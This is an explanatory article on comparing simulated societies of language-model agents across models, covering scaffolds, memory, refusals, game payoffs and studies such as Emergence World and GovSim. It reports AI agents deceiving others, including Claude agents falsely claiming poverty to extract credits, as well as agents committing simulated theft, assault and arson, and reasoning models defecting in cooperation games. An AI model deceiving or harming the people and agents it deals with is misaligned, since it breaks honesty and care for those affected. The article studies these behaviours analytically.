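# Capability, memory and refusal differences in comparisons of AI agent societies

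## What an agent society is and why its behaviour can differ between models

An agent society is a group of language-model agents that interact repeatedly in a shared environment and can affect one another. Researchers use these societies to study how software agents cooperate, trade, break rules and govern themselves, and some use them as rough stand-ins for human groups. An early and influential example is Smallville, the simulated village in *Generative Agents* (2023), whose 25 characters each began with a one-paragraph biography. The characters made new acquaintances, spread the news that one of them was running for mayor, and held a Valentine's Day party after the researchers gave the idea to a single character.

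Every agent has two parts. The underlying model is the language model, chat-trained or not, that makes the agent's decisions. The scaffold is the software around it, which includes the prompts, the tools, the memory store and the rules for reading the model's output. Researchers can keep the scaffold and the simulated world the same, swap in another company's model and run the simulation again. The agents in the new society often differ from those in the old one in how much they cooperate, commit crime or vote. Culture may explain some of this, since each model learned from different text and may bring different norms into the simulation. But the models also differ in how well they reason, how much of their memory they can use, how reliably they follow instructions and what they refuse to do, and any of these can change how a society turns out.

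### How an agent takes a turn

An agent acts in a loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the agent perceives its surroundings, retrieves relevant memories, plans, acts and occasionally reflects on what has happened. Each pass through the loop covers ten seconds of game time.

The loop starts with observation. The scaffold gathers what the agent can currently see, such as who is nearby and what they are doing, and then searches the agent's memory store for past events that bear on the moment. Smallville's scaffold ranked memories by a weighted sum of three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

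score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Relevance measured how close the memory's text was in meaning to the present situation. The scaffold prompted the language model to rate each event's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). A different model would have given different ratings, so the contents of an agent's memory depend partly on the model.

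The next stage is the model call, in which the scaffold assembles observations and memories into a prompt and sends it to the model. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated ecology of agents, the prompt contains what the agent perceives, the messages it has received, its notes from the previous step and a list of permitted actions. The model must pick exactly one action, reply in a fixed format and write new notes, within a size limit, for the next step.

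The simulated world cannot act on free text, so a program must turn the reply into a move. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes this stage for a game in which players have secret roles, talk, vote and kill at night. A parser extracts the intended action, a second component removes or rejects material that does not belong in the game, and a validator checks the move against the rules. When parsing or validation fails, a fallback policy plays a safe legal action where possible, and the system records the failure.

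Finally, the world changes, and every agent next observes the changed world. In some simulations, ordinary code decides what happens. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents can vote only at the town hall; the software blocks a vote from anywhere else, whatever the agent argues. Other simulations put a referee between the agents and the world. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) has a "World Master" that checks whether a proposed action is feasible. In Concordia, a simulation framework that *Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses, the corresponding "Game Master" is itself a generative model, which turns the agents' actions into new observations. A researcher who swaps models in such a system has to say whether the referee changed as well as the agents.

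One complete simulation of one society, from the first turn to the last, is a run.

### Where a model's social habits come from

Inherited culture means the norms, stories, values and social habits that a model learns from its training text and brings into the simulation. It can come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of books, web pages and other writing. Developers then usually train it further as an assistant, using example answers and ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions, replies politely and declines some requests. An agent's readiness to share could come from the many stories in its pretraining text in which sharing ends well, or equally from an assistant's habit of agreeing with whoever is in the conversation.

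*Generative Agents* starts from the premise that language models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data. It also reports that the agents in Smallville, its simulated town, could sound overly formal, and gives instruction tuning, which is training on instructions paired with good responses, as the likely reason. That explanation was untested and concerned only the tone of one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but instruction tuning could also explain why agents are kind or obey rules. A town's low crime may therefore result from assistant training rather than from the culture in the model's pretraining data.

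### Four other differences between models

In this setting, a confound is a difference between models, other than inherited culture, that could produce the observed social difference. The confounds that come up most often are reasoning skill, usable memory, instruction following and refusals.

Reasoning skill matters wherever good intentions need arithmetic. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which, among other scenarios, five agents fish the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see one another's choices and talk, after which the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. The largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's is

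f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the current stock and g, the growth multiplier, is 2. For a full lake f(t) is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Now suppose that all five agents mean to conserve, in the sense that their written reasoning states that aim, but they miscalculate the safe share as 12 tons and stick to it. The first month's catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, and the fishery is gone. An observer who looked only at the catches would call this society greedy.

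Researchers often summarise a model's skill with a capability index, a single score that combines its results on many tests. This general score may not reflect how well the model does the particular calculation needed in the fishery.

An agent's memory depends on both the scaffold and the model. The scaffold sets the history length, which is the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied it from 0 to 80. The model determines the effective context, which is the amount of text it can use reliably and may be less than the amount it accepts. Suppose a town agrees on a quota in its first week. A month later the agreement is still in every agent's prompt, but one model no longer uses it. Its agents exceed the quota, their neighbours see a broken promise and stop cooperating, and the records show a low-trust society. When agents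 write their own notes, as in *TerraLingua*, a model that summarises badly can lose the agreement even sooner, despite having the same memory allowance as the other models.

Social statistics often don't show when agents have failed to follow instructions. The valid-action rate is the share of an agent's outputs that the environment can read and carry out. If a model chooses to vote for a new law but leaves a bracket out of the required format, the parser rejects the reply and the environment may record a skipped turn. If this happens often enough, the town has low turnout and few laws, which looks like political apathy. A similar failure can occur when an agent never works out that it must walk to the town hall before voting.

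A refusal is an output in which the model, or a filter around it, declines the requested action or role. For example, a model playing a character whose secret role is to kill at night may refuse to name a victim. Its reply then contains no legal move, the fallback may again skip the turn, and nobody dies that night. Judged by the number of killings, this society looks peaceful, though the agents may have had no view about peace among villagers. Refusals can also lead to more wrongdoing, because a thief whom the other agents decline to punish or expel is free to keep stealing.

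### What a change of model can show

Piatti and colleagues express a simulation as a function of the set of agents, the underlying model, the agent architecture (called the scaffold here) and the dynamics of the environment. The function's output is the agents' joint course of action. A comparison between models changes the underlying model and holds the other three inputs fixed.

The fourth input, the model, combines inherited culture, reasoning skill, usable memory, instruction following and refusals. Each of these affects what individual agents do, which in turn affects what becomes of the society. Replacing the model changes all of them at once, so if the two societies differ across repeated runs, the researcher knows that the model matters but not which of these properties caused the difference. Keeping the scaffold fixed does not guarantee equal treatment, because a prompt or an answer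 format may suit one model better than another.

Akkil and colleagues write, in defining their measure of crime, that a high count under identical rules makes coercive behaviour "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". That inference is reasonable if the result holds up over enough runs, though their limitations section is more cautious and presents the results as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. Attributing the behaviour to a model's training data is a stronger claim. Two models can also differ in size, assistant training or the filters that a company places around them, and any of these could produce the gap even if their pretraining text were the same.

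Evidence that training data caused a difference in behaviour would not show that the data's cultural content caused it. A model also learns arithmetic from its data, so reasoning skill can be a mediator, a factor through which the data affects behaviour. One way to separate these influences is a within-model experiment, which keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) fixed and changes one condition, such as history length, so that differences in training cannot explain any change in the society.

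### The standard games

Much of the evidence comes from short games with fixed payoffs, which agents play repeatedly. The versions described here come from Liu and colleagues, who tell the agents that after each round there is a 99% chance of another.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 200 points; if both defect, each gets 100. If only one defects, the defector gets 300 and the cooperator gets the lowest score in the game. In any single round, a player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

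The public goods game has three players, who each hold 1 point and either keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so everyone ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the player who contributed it, so an individual does better by keeping it.

In the trust game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only the first player defects, the first gets 20 and the second gets nothing. If only the second defects, the second gets 6 and the first gets 2. Only the first player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but the second has reason to defect too because they expect the first to do so. The players choose simultaneously, unlike in the classic trust game, where one hands over money and the other then decides how much to return.

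Liu and colleagues add the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum from 2 to 5. If the claims are equal, each player receives that sum. Otherwise, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2, and the other player receives the lower claim minus 2. Cooperation means claiming 5.

### How repetition enlarges small differences

In a single round, a slightly more careless agent does slightly worse. Over many rounds the gap can grow, because each round starts from what the last one left behind. The fishery makes this exact. If the agents together take e tons more than the safe 50 every month, the shortfall s from a full lake follows the rule

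next s = 2(s + e)

With e at 10, the shortfall goes from 0 to 20 to 60, and the lake is empty in the third month. With e at 5, or one extra ton per agent, it lasts until the fourth. Over the twelve months of a full simulation, agents who take 10 tons each catch 600 tons in total, while agents who take 12 catch 160. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects course. Real GovSim agents see the stock falling and can discuss it, though not every model makes use of that chance. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery and found that large models could sustain it unaided, while smaller ones failed unless the prompt told them how large a catch would shrink the stock.

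Retaliation works in a similar way. In Liu and colleagues' account, one stray defection provokes another, and the record of both stays in the prompt, which makes further defections more likely. The original defection stays in the prompt for two rounds with a history length of 2, and for eighty rounds with a history length of 80. The starting differences can be less obvious in simulated towns. Akkil and colleagues report that small first-day differences in which tools agents used and how they communicated had grown into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week.

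The same process also amplifies chance differences between runs. Liu and colleagues ran one model, Llama-4-Scout-17B, three times at each history length in the public goods game. The standard deviation of its cooperation rate across runs was 0.2 percentage points with two rounds of history and 24 points with eighty. The model was the same in every run, so two societies can end up far apart by chance alone. Because the agents in a run share a single history, a world of ten agents counts as one observation of its model, not ten.

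## Simulated towns run on different companies' models

Before anyone compared whole towns this way, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes compared three companies' models in a much simpler setting. Their *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) used the donor game, in which one agent gives up some points and the recipient gets twice as many. Partners keep changing, so a generous agent gains only if others notice its generosity and reward it later. Each agent could see how its partner had recently treated others. After each generation, the higher-scoring half of the agents stayed, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

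Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much higher average scores than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which outscored societies of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also spend points to reduce another agent's points, Claude's scores rose further, but the other two models' scores did not. Vallinder and Hughes also found that results varied between runs of the same model. The ranking may reflect different norms about giving, but the models may also have differed in their ability to work out that a good reputation is worth giving up points for in this game.

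Emergence World, described in a May 2026 paper by the New York company Emergence AI, extended this kind of comparison from a single repeated decision to a town with laws, money, buildings and violence. It is now the best known of these comparisons, largely because of its crime figures.

### How the towns worked

Akkil and colleagues ran five towns in parallel for 15 days, with ten agents in each. One town ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, one on Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, one on Gemini 3 Flash from Google and one on GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth mixed the models, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Every town had the same map of more than 40 locations, the same weather and news, and the same ten characters. The characters included Kade, a "risk researcher" who bets on uncertain outcomes, and Flora, a "resource strategist" who tries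 to change how money moves through the town.

Agents act only through tools, and there are more than 120 of them. About 30 are always available, including those for walking, sending messages and saving memories. Another 40 or so become available when an agent's recent reasoning suggests they are relevant. Up to 50 more depend on circumstances. For example, an agent must be in the library to do research. Agents never see the complete list, so finding out what they can do is part of the task. They can also write new tools and ask the town to approve them.

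Each agent had three memory systems: a timestamped record of events and conversations, a diary in which it summarised its experiences, and a record of its relationships with the other agents. These systems were the same for all the models, but each model ran with its company's default context settings, so the agents may have differed in how much memory they could use.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it must go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present evidence of their recent achievements, and their peers vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also ask others for credits or steal them. The town can also vote to remove an agent, which counts as a death.

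The agents start with a constitution of five articles, which they can extend. A proposal passes when 70% of the agents support it, and the software counts the proposer as a supporter. The crime figure includes only successful punches, thefts and arsons, so a town can have a lower figure because its agents fail more often, even if they attempt just as many crimes.

### What happened in the five towns

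The table combines the paper's results with the crime totals that Akkil and colleagues give in the company's own account. Most news reports repeated those totals. The mixed town has two conflicting totals.

| Town | Alive at end | Crimes | Crimes per 100 actions | Votes | New articles | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
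| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4.6 | Few before the town died out | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | About 1.4, using 237 | Highest participation of the five | 15 | 12 |

Claude's agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the prompt had told agents not to vote for everything. But the voting rule probably exaggerates the consensus, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer. The 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each. If a proposal's supporters voted first, it could have passed before three opponents' votes were recorded.

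Gemini's agents disagreed more, rejecting 27% of their 26 proposals, according to Gizmodo. They also talked a lot and built elaborate shared stories that the town's records did not support. Fires and fights continued to the end, but all ten agents survived.

Violence in Grok's town started within hours. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, who punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc* reports more than 100 physical assaults, dozens of attempted thefts and six arsons in the town. All ten agents were dead in about four days.

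GPT-5-mini's agents died within a week. Gizmodo counts two proposals in their town, and the paper reports that nobody voted on them. heise online's *Research simulation* says the town enacted two laws, which seems unlikely because laws required 70% support. heise online may have mistaken the proposals for laws.

### Crimes per day, per agent and per action

Grok's and Gemini's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, with 183 crimes in 4 days in Grok's and 683 in 15 days in Gemini's. News reports such as Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, and Donmez (2026) give the totals, which are almost four times as high for Gemini's town because it lasted almost four times as long.

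Deaths make the daily crime rate hard to interpret because dead agents can't commit crimes or be victims of them. A punch, for example, needs two living agents in the same place, and a fall from ten agents to five cuts the number of possible pairs from 45 to 10. A shrinking town could therefore keep the same daily total only if its survivors became more violent.

One way to allow for this is to divide the number of crimes by agent-days, where one agent-day is one agent alive for one day. All of Gemini's agents survived, so its town had 150 agent-days and 4.6 crimes per agent-day. Grok's town had at most 40 agent-days, so its rate was at least 4.6. The exact rate depends on when each agent died, and would be 6.5 if an average of seven agents were alive over the four days.

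Averages also don't show when the crimes happened. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label every logged action, and published its running totals by date. Over the first five calendar dates, it flagged 399 violations in Grok's town and 167 in Gemini's. These counts are too high because they include failed attempts and mentions of crimes. Scaling each town's flags to its final crime total gives about 176 crimes in Grok's town and 112 in Gemini's. So Grok's town was probably more violent while both were running, and Gemini's average rose later. The same table shows Grok's agents still active on a sixth date, which suggests that "four days" is approximate.

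Gemini's agents again rank above Grok's on crimes per action, at 5.3% against 4.6%. If these rates use the same crimes as the totals, Grok's agents took roughly 4,000 actions and Gemini's 13,000. That is about 1,000 a day in Grok's town and 860 in Gemini's, so Grok's agents could commit as many crimes per day with a lower rate per action. This measure is also imperfect, because an agent that writes more diary entries lowers its crime rate without committing fewer crimes. It still helps explain the low total for GPT-5-mini. That town had about 340 times fewer crimes than Gemini's but a rate per action only 13 times lower, so much of the difference in totals came from its agents taking fewer actions.

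By all of these measures, the Grok and Gemini towns were far more violent than the Claude and GPT-5-mini towns, but whether Grok's or Gemini's was worse depends on the measure.

### The mixed town's missing crimes

The company's account and IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* both report 352 crimes in the mixed town, and heise online reports "over 350". But the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237: 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 other violations.

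Different definitions of crime don't clearly explain the other 115. Akkil and colleagues list intimidation under the crime indicator in the project's code repository but leave it out of the paper's definition, yet the lower count already seems to include some intimidation. The breakdown gives Kade two thefts and one other violation, which the paper's account of that episode identifies as a threat. The arson counts also differ, with 28 for Flora in the breakdown and 56 in an appendix. The published figures don't show which total is right.

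The mixed town had more crimes than Grok's town and fewer than Gemini's, whichever total is used. The discrepancy matters more for comparisons between models inside the mixed town. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes, and the three Grok agents committed 10. If the missing 115 crimes were spread in the same proportions, the comparison would change little. If they all belonged to the Grok agents, which is unlikely, their rate would be 5.5% instead of 0.4%.

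It is also unclear why crime in this town levelled off. The paper suggests either that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had developed some restraint. The company's account mentions a simpler possibility, which is that seven of the ten agents died. It also describes Mira casting the deciding vote for its own removal. Antena 3 identifies Mira as a Gemini agent, and nobody died in Gemini's own town, so this probably happened in the mixed one. If so, the town lost one of its two main offenders, which would reduce crime even if the remaining agents hadn't changed.

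### Few crimes for different reasons

The low crime count in GPT-5-mini's town may reflect inactivity rather than restraint. Its agents committed two crimes, but they cast no votes and failed to keep themselves alive, even though the prompt warned them in capital letters that they would die at zero energy. Akkil and colleagues report that only 21% of the standard tools had at least three users in this town, and only 24% of the buildings had at least three visitors. The town's early end doesn't fully explain these low figures, because Grok's town died out sooner and reached 56% for tools and 65% for buildings.

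To punch someone, an agent has to find another agent and choose the right tool. Agents that rarely did either would have had a low crime count whatever their attitude to violence. Direct tests of competence are needed to tell whether they lacked the skill to survive or didn't try. The scaffold also discards anything an agent writes outside a tool call, so a refusal in ordinary prose would have had no effect on the town.

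Claude's agents kept everyone alive, visited most of the map and added 32 articles to the constitution, so incompetence can't explain their lack of crime. But they had the most verified deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and asked each for one credit, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits to spend.

These counts don't establish that Claude's agents lied the most. Almost all of the deceptions in Claude's town were false claims of poverty, which the researchers could check against the ledger. Eight of the flagged statements in Gemini's town and nine in the mixed town were stories that no record could confirm or refute. The count also treats a lie told to five agents as five deceptions. The 29 flags in Claude's town came from about six episodes, and 11 of those flags belonged to experiments that the agents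 had declared in advance, which is why the verified figure is 18. The runs also differed in length. Claude's town had 18 deceptions in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, and Grok's had 4 in 4 days, or one a day.

Claude's town was peaceful, but its agents did tell lies, so good behavior in every respect probably doesn't explain the peace. The paper lists deception among the prohibited acts, but the prompts and tool descriptions it reproduces use the words "criminal" or "illegal" only for violence, theft and arson. Claude's agents lied but never committed the acts labeled this way, a pattern that would fit assistant training that makes a model heed explicit warnings.

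The instructions may also have encouraged some of the crime. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", but also labels physical violence as criminal. Anchor's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", by physical confrontation if necessary, and Blackbox's instructions include "take what you can". These roles give a model reasons to hit people and steal from them, which conflict with the prompt's warnings. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas, but the results also depend on whether a model gives more weight to its role or to the warnings.

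### The same model in different company

The mixed town is the best evidence that a model's crime rate is not fixed. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, GPT-5-mini's barely changed, from 0.4% to 0.5%, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. But the Grok agents could also have had far fewer fights because fewer of the agents they hit struck back, even if their norms and their own readiness to retaliate hadn't changed. In Grok's own town, an agent that threw a punch hit another Grok agent, which tended to hit back. In the mixed town, seven of the ten agents ran on other models, and many of those may not have retaliated.

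The two figures also cover different characters, with the 4.6% covering all ten and the 0.4% covering only Blackbox, the scientist Genome and the engineer Anvil. Character or the course of events can make a large difference even when the model is the same. In the mixed town, Flora's crime rate was 7.8% and Anchor's was 0.6%, though both ran on Gemini. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both towns, over several runs.

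Reports that the mixed town corrupted Claude agents are based on only three acts in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. The company's account says that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", and Donmez reports "theft, coercion, and other misconduct". On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent committed no crimes. The provocation probably mattered, since Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in Claude's own town, but one episode is weak evidence that Claude agents pick up the norms of those around them.

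Kade is better evidence that the model matters. With the same role and instructions, Kade had a crime rate of 0.07% when run on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when run on Grok in Grok's town. The character can't explain this gap, but the neighbours also changed and could account for a large part of it.

### How much to credit the model

This result is in some tension with the paper's claim that a high crime count is "attributable to the model", because the same Grok model had two very different rates under the same written rules. An agent's environment includes the other agents, so the claim can apply at most to a whole town running on one model, where that model runs both the agent and its neighbours.

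Akkil and colleagues are cautious about causal claims. They report one representative run for each town, so they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. To address the worry that the results were due to chance, they say they ran every configuration several times and that each town's general character stayed the same, although the numbers varied.

That reply is partly convincing, because luck is a poor explanation for the contrast if Grok's town died out every time and Claude's survived every time. But the authors give the number of runs only as "several" and don't publish the results of the others. They also assigned the general descriptions themselves, using a rubric they call intentionally coarse, and had not yet reported how well other raters would agree with them. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence for large contrasts, such as extinction versus survival, than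 for the ranking of Gemini and Grok by crime or of Claude and the mixed town by deception.

More runs would not show which property of a model caused its town's results. The study matched models by cost tier, using cheaper versions instead of each company's best. The paper gives the expense of running ten agents for many days as the reason and includes a warning that flagship models might behave differently. Models that cost about the same can differ in ability, and these four don't hold the same place in their companies' ranges. Three are the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of their families, while Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range, above the smaller Haiku. The town that did best on survival and crime may also have had the strongest model.

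The Grok agents had another possible handicap. The model identifier in the paper's appendix shows that they ran on the non-reasoning variant of Grok 4.1 Fast, which answers without first working through the problem at length. An agent that skips this step may be more likely to throw a punch when insulted and less likely to notice that it is running out of energy. If so, the choice of variant would explain part of what looks like an aggressive culture.

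Finally, every agent's prompt named the model that it ran on. Training text includes what people say about each company's models, so an agent told that its "brain" is Grok might behave the way that text describes Grok. This would be a narrow kind of influence from training text, and the researchers could test for it by leaving the name out.

A second season of Emergence World may help separate some of these influences. The repository's plan replaces the four models with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning version of Grok 4.2 and GPT-5.4, and Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) described the new season as under way in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 150.7 for Gemini 3 Flash, so at least one company's town will have a more capable model than before. If Grok's town survives this time, the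 new model's reasoning, general ability and newer training will all be possible explanations.

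## Does capability predict cooperation across models?

Four or five towns are too few to show whether more capable models tend to form more cooperative societies. That takes a larger set of models, all given the same task, and a separate measure of each model's ability. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried this with eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* and found almost no relationship between ability and group performance. Other researchers have mostly found less cooperation among "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, than among models that answer directly. In shared-fishery tasks, larger models have usually cooperated better. These results conflict less than they seem to, because careful calculation favours cooperation in some tasks and keeping everything for oneself in others.

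### Eight models and one correlation

Yadav and colleagues put ten agents, all running on the same model, in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents start with different pieces of information, 100 in all, and a public directory shows who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task requires four particular pieces. Agents can ask one another for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, which earn revenue. Every agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue. An agent gains nothing for itself by sending a piece, but it keeps a copy and incurs no penalty, whereas cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own payoff.

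For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every task as soon as it can. It completed 204 tasks on average. Over five runs each, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9% of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 64.7%, o3-mini 50.4%, DeepSeek-R1 45.8%, GPT-5-mini 38.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.5%, o3 16.9% and GPT-4.1-mini 5.8%.

The measure of ability was each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The correlation between this score and output was r = 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that if ability and output were unrelated, samples of eight models would show a correlation at least this far from zero 71% of the time.

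Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability "does not predict cooperation", but eight models are too few to support such a firm conclusion. A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. Fisher's transformation converts r into a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.16, z is 0.161. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With eight models, that is 1/√5, or 0.447. The 95% interval for z is 0.161 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.715 to 1.038. Converting both ends back gives an interval for r of about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

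With eight models, r must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it less than a quarter of the time. If r stayed at 0.16, it would take about 29 models to bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval below 0.5. More runs of the same eight models would make each output figure more precise, but the sample would still be eight models.

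The result for o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the correlation. It is a counterexample to the idea that a more capable model always does better. Yadav and colleagues describe o3 as more capable, but its agents completed 34 tasks on average, while o3-mini's completed 103. o3-mini also did better when they shortened the simulation to 10 rounds, lengthened it to 30 or doubled the number of agents. An appendix table in the analysis of the agents' private reasoning lists only 27 tasks per run for o3-mini, but all the paper's other figures for the standard set-up give 103.

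Output is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. GPT-5-mini's agents submitted 95% of the tasks they had the pieces for but answered 45% of requests. GPT-4.1-mini's agents answered 77% of requests but submitted 11% of the tasks they could have finished. Across the eight models, output and the share of requests answered correlate at only about 0.57. A low total can come from withholding information or from failing to finish work. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues ran a further experiment that automates half of the exchange, which a later section covers.

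### What a capability score measures

Which models come out on top of a capability index depends on the results that go into it. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On that scale, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

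where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes. The rating measures how much users like a model's answers, which depends on tone, length and formatting as well as on correctness.

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of hard problems with known answers, often in mathematics or science, and the score is the percentage that the model gets right. Epoch AI's index, mentioned in the previous section, combines many benchmarks. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then finds the values that best fit the published scores, on the assumption that

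expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This lets Epoch compare models that did not all take the same tests.

These measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model writes clear, friendly answers and solves 40% of a set of competition problems, while another writes curt answers and solves 70%. Users who want recipes and cover letters may well prefer the friendly model, so it could rank higher on Chatbot Arena despite its lower benchmark score. The friendly model's place on Epoch's index would depend on which benchmarks the index includes and how long each model could reason during the tests.

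Arena users are likely to prefer helpful answers to refusals, so a model's Arena rating partly reflects its assistant training. That training may also make agents more cooperative, in which case ratings and cooperation could rise together even if reasoning skill had no effect.

The standard tests also rarely involve other agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only two multi-agent benchmarks among the hundreds that popular leaderboards track. A test closer to the task of Yadav and colleagues' agents, such as one on planning requests over several rounds, might predict those agents' output better than Arena ratings do.

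### Reasoning models in public goods games

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents, all on the same model, play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups. Members of one group can reward and punish each other, and members of the other cannot. Each agent then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. Its payoff from this stage is

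payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

where c is the agent's own contribution and N is the number of agents in its group. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Agents who joined the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens to spend on them. One token buys a reward worth 1 token to another member or a punishment that costs that member 3. Agents see the past five rounds but cannot talk, and the prompt does not tell them what to aim for.

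The four models without special reasoning training contributed the most, with Llama-3.3-70B averaging 18.7 tokens per round, GPT-4o-mini 14.9, DeepSeek-V3 14.3 and GPT-4o 13.7. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2, while o3-mini contributed 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. o1-mini's agents gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, while agents using the four models without special reasoning training never gave that few.

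All three reasoning models in this comparison come from OpenAI, while the others come from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. With o3-mini's settings counted separately, the reasoning models contribute an average of 5.9 fewer tokens than the others. The gap narrows to 4.8 among OpenAI's models alone, where every reasoning model still contributes less than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The company alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but OpenAI's models also differ from one another in size, age and training. Contributions from o3-mini rose with its reasoning setting, which goes against the general pattern, but that evidence is thin because the high setting had only one run. o1-preview also had only one run.

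The ranking also depends on whether it uses contributions or earnings. GPT-4o-mini's agents contributed more than GPT-4o's but earned less, at 41.4 tokens a round against 48.1. They also earned less than o3-mini's agents at the low setting, which earned 43.7. The reasoning models earned less on average than the other models, but the two groups' earnings overlap.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares more closely related models, using one with reasoning and one without from each of four companies. Each model played several one-shot games 100 times. In the public goods game, four players each hold 100 points and contribute all or nothing, and the pool doubles before the players split it equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give 100 points to a partner, who receives 200. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

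| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same model, extended thinking on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

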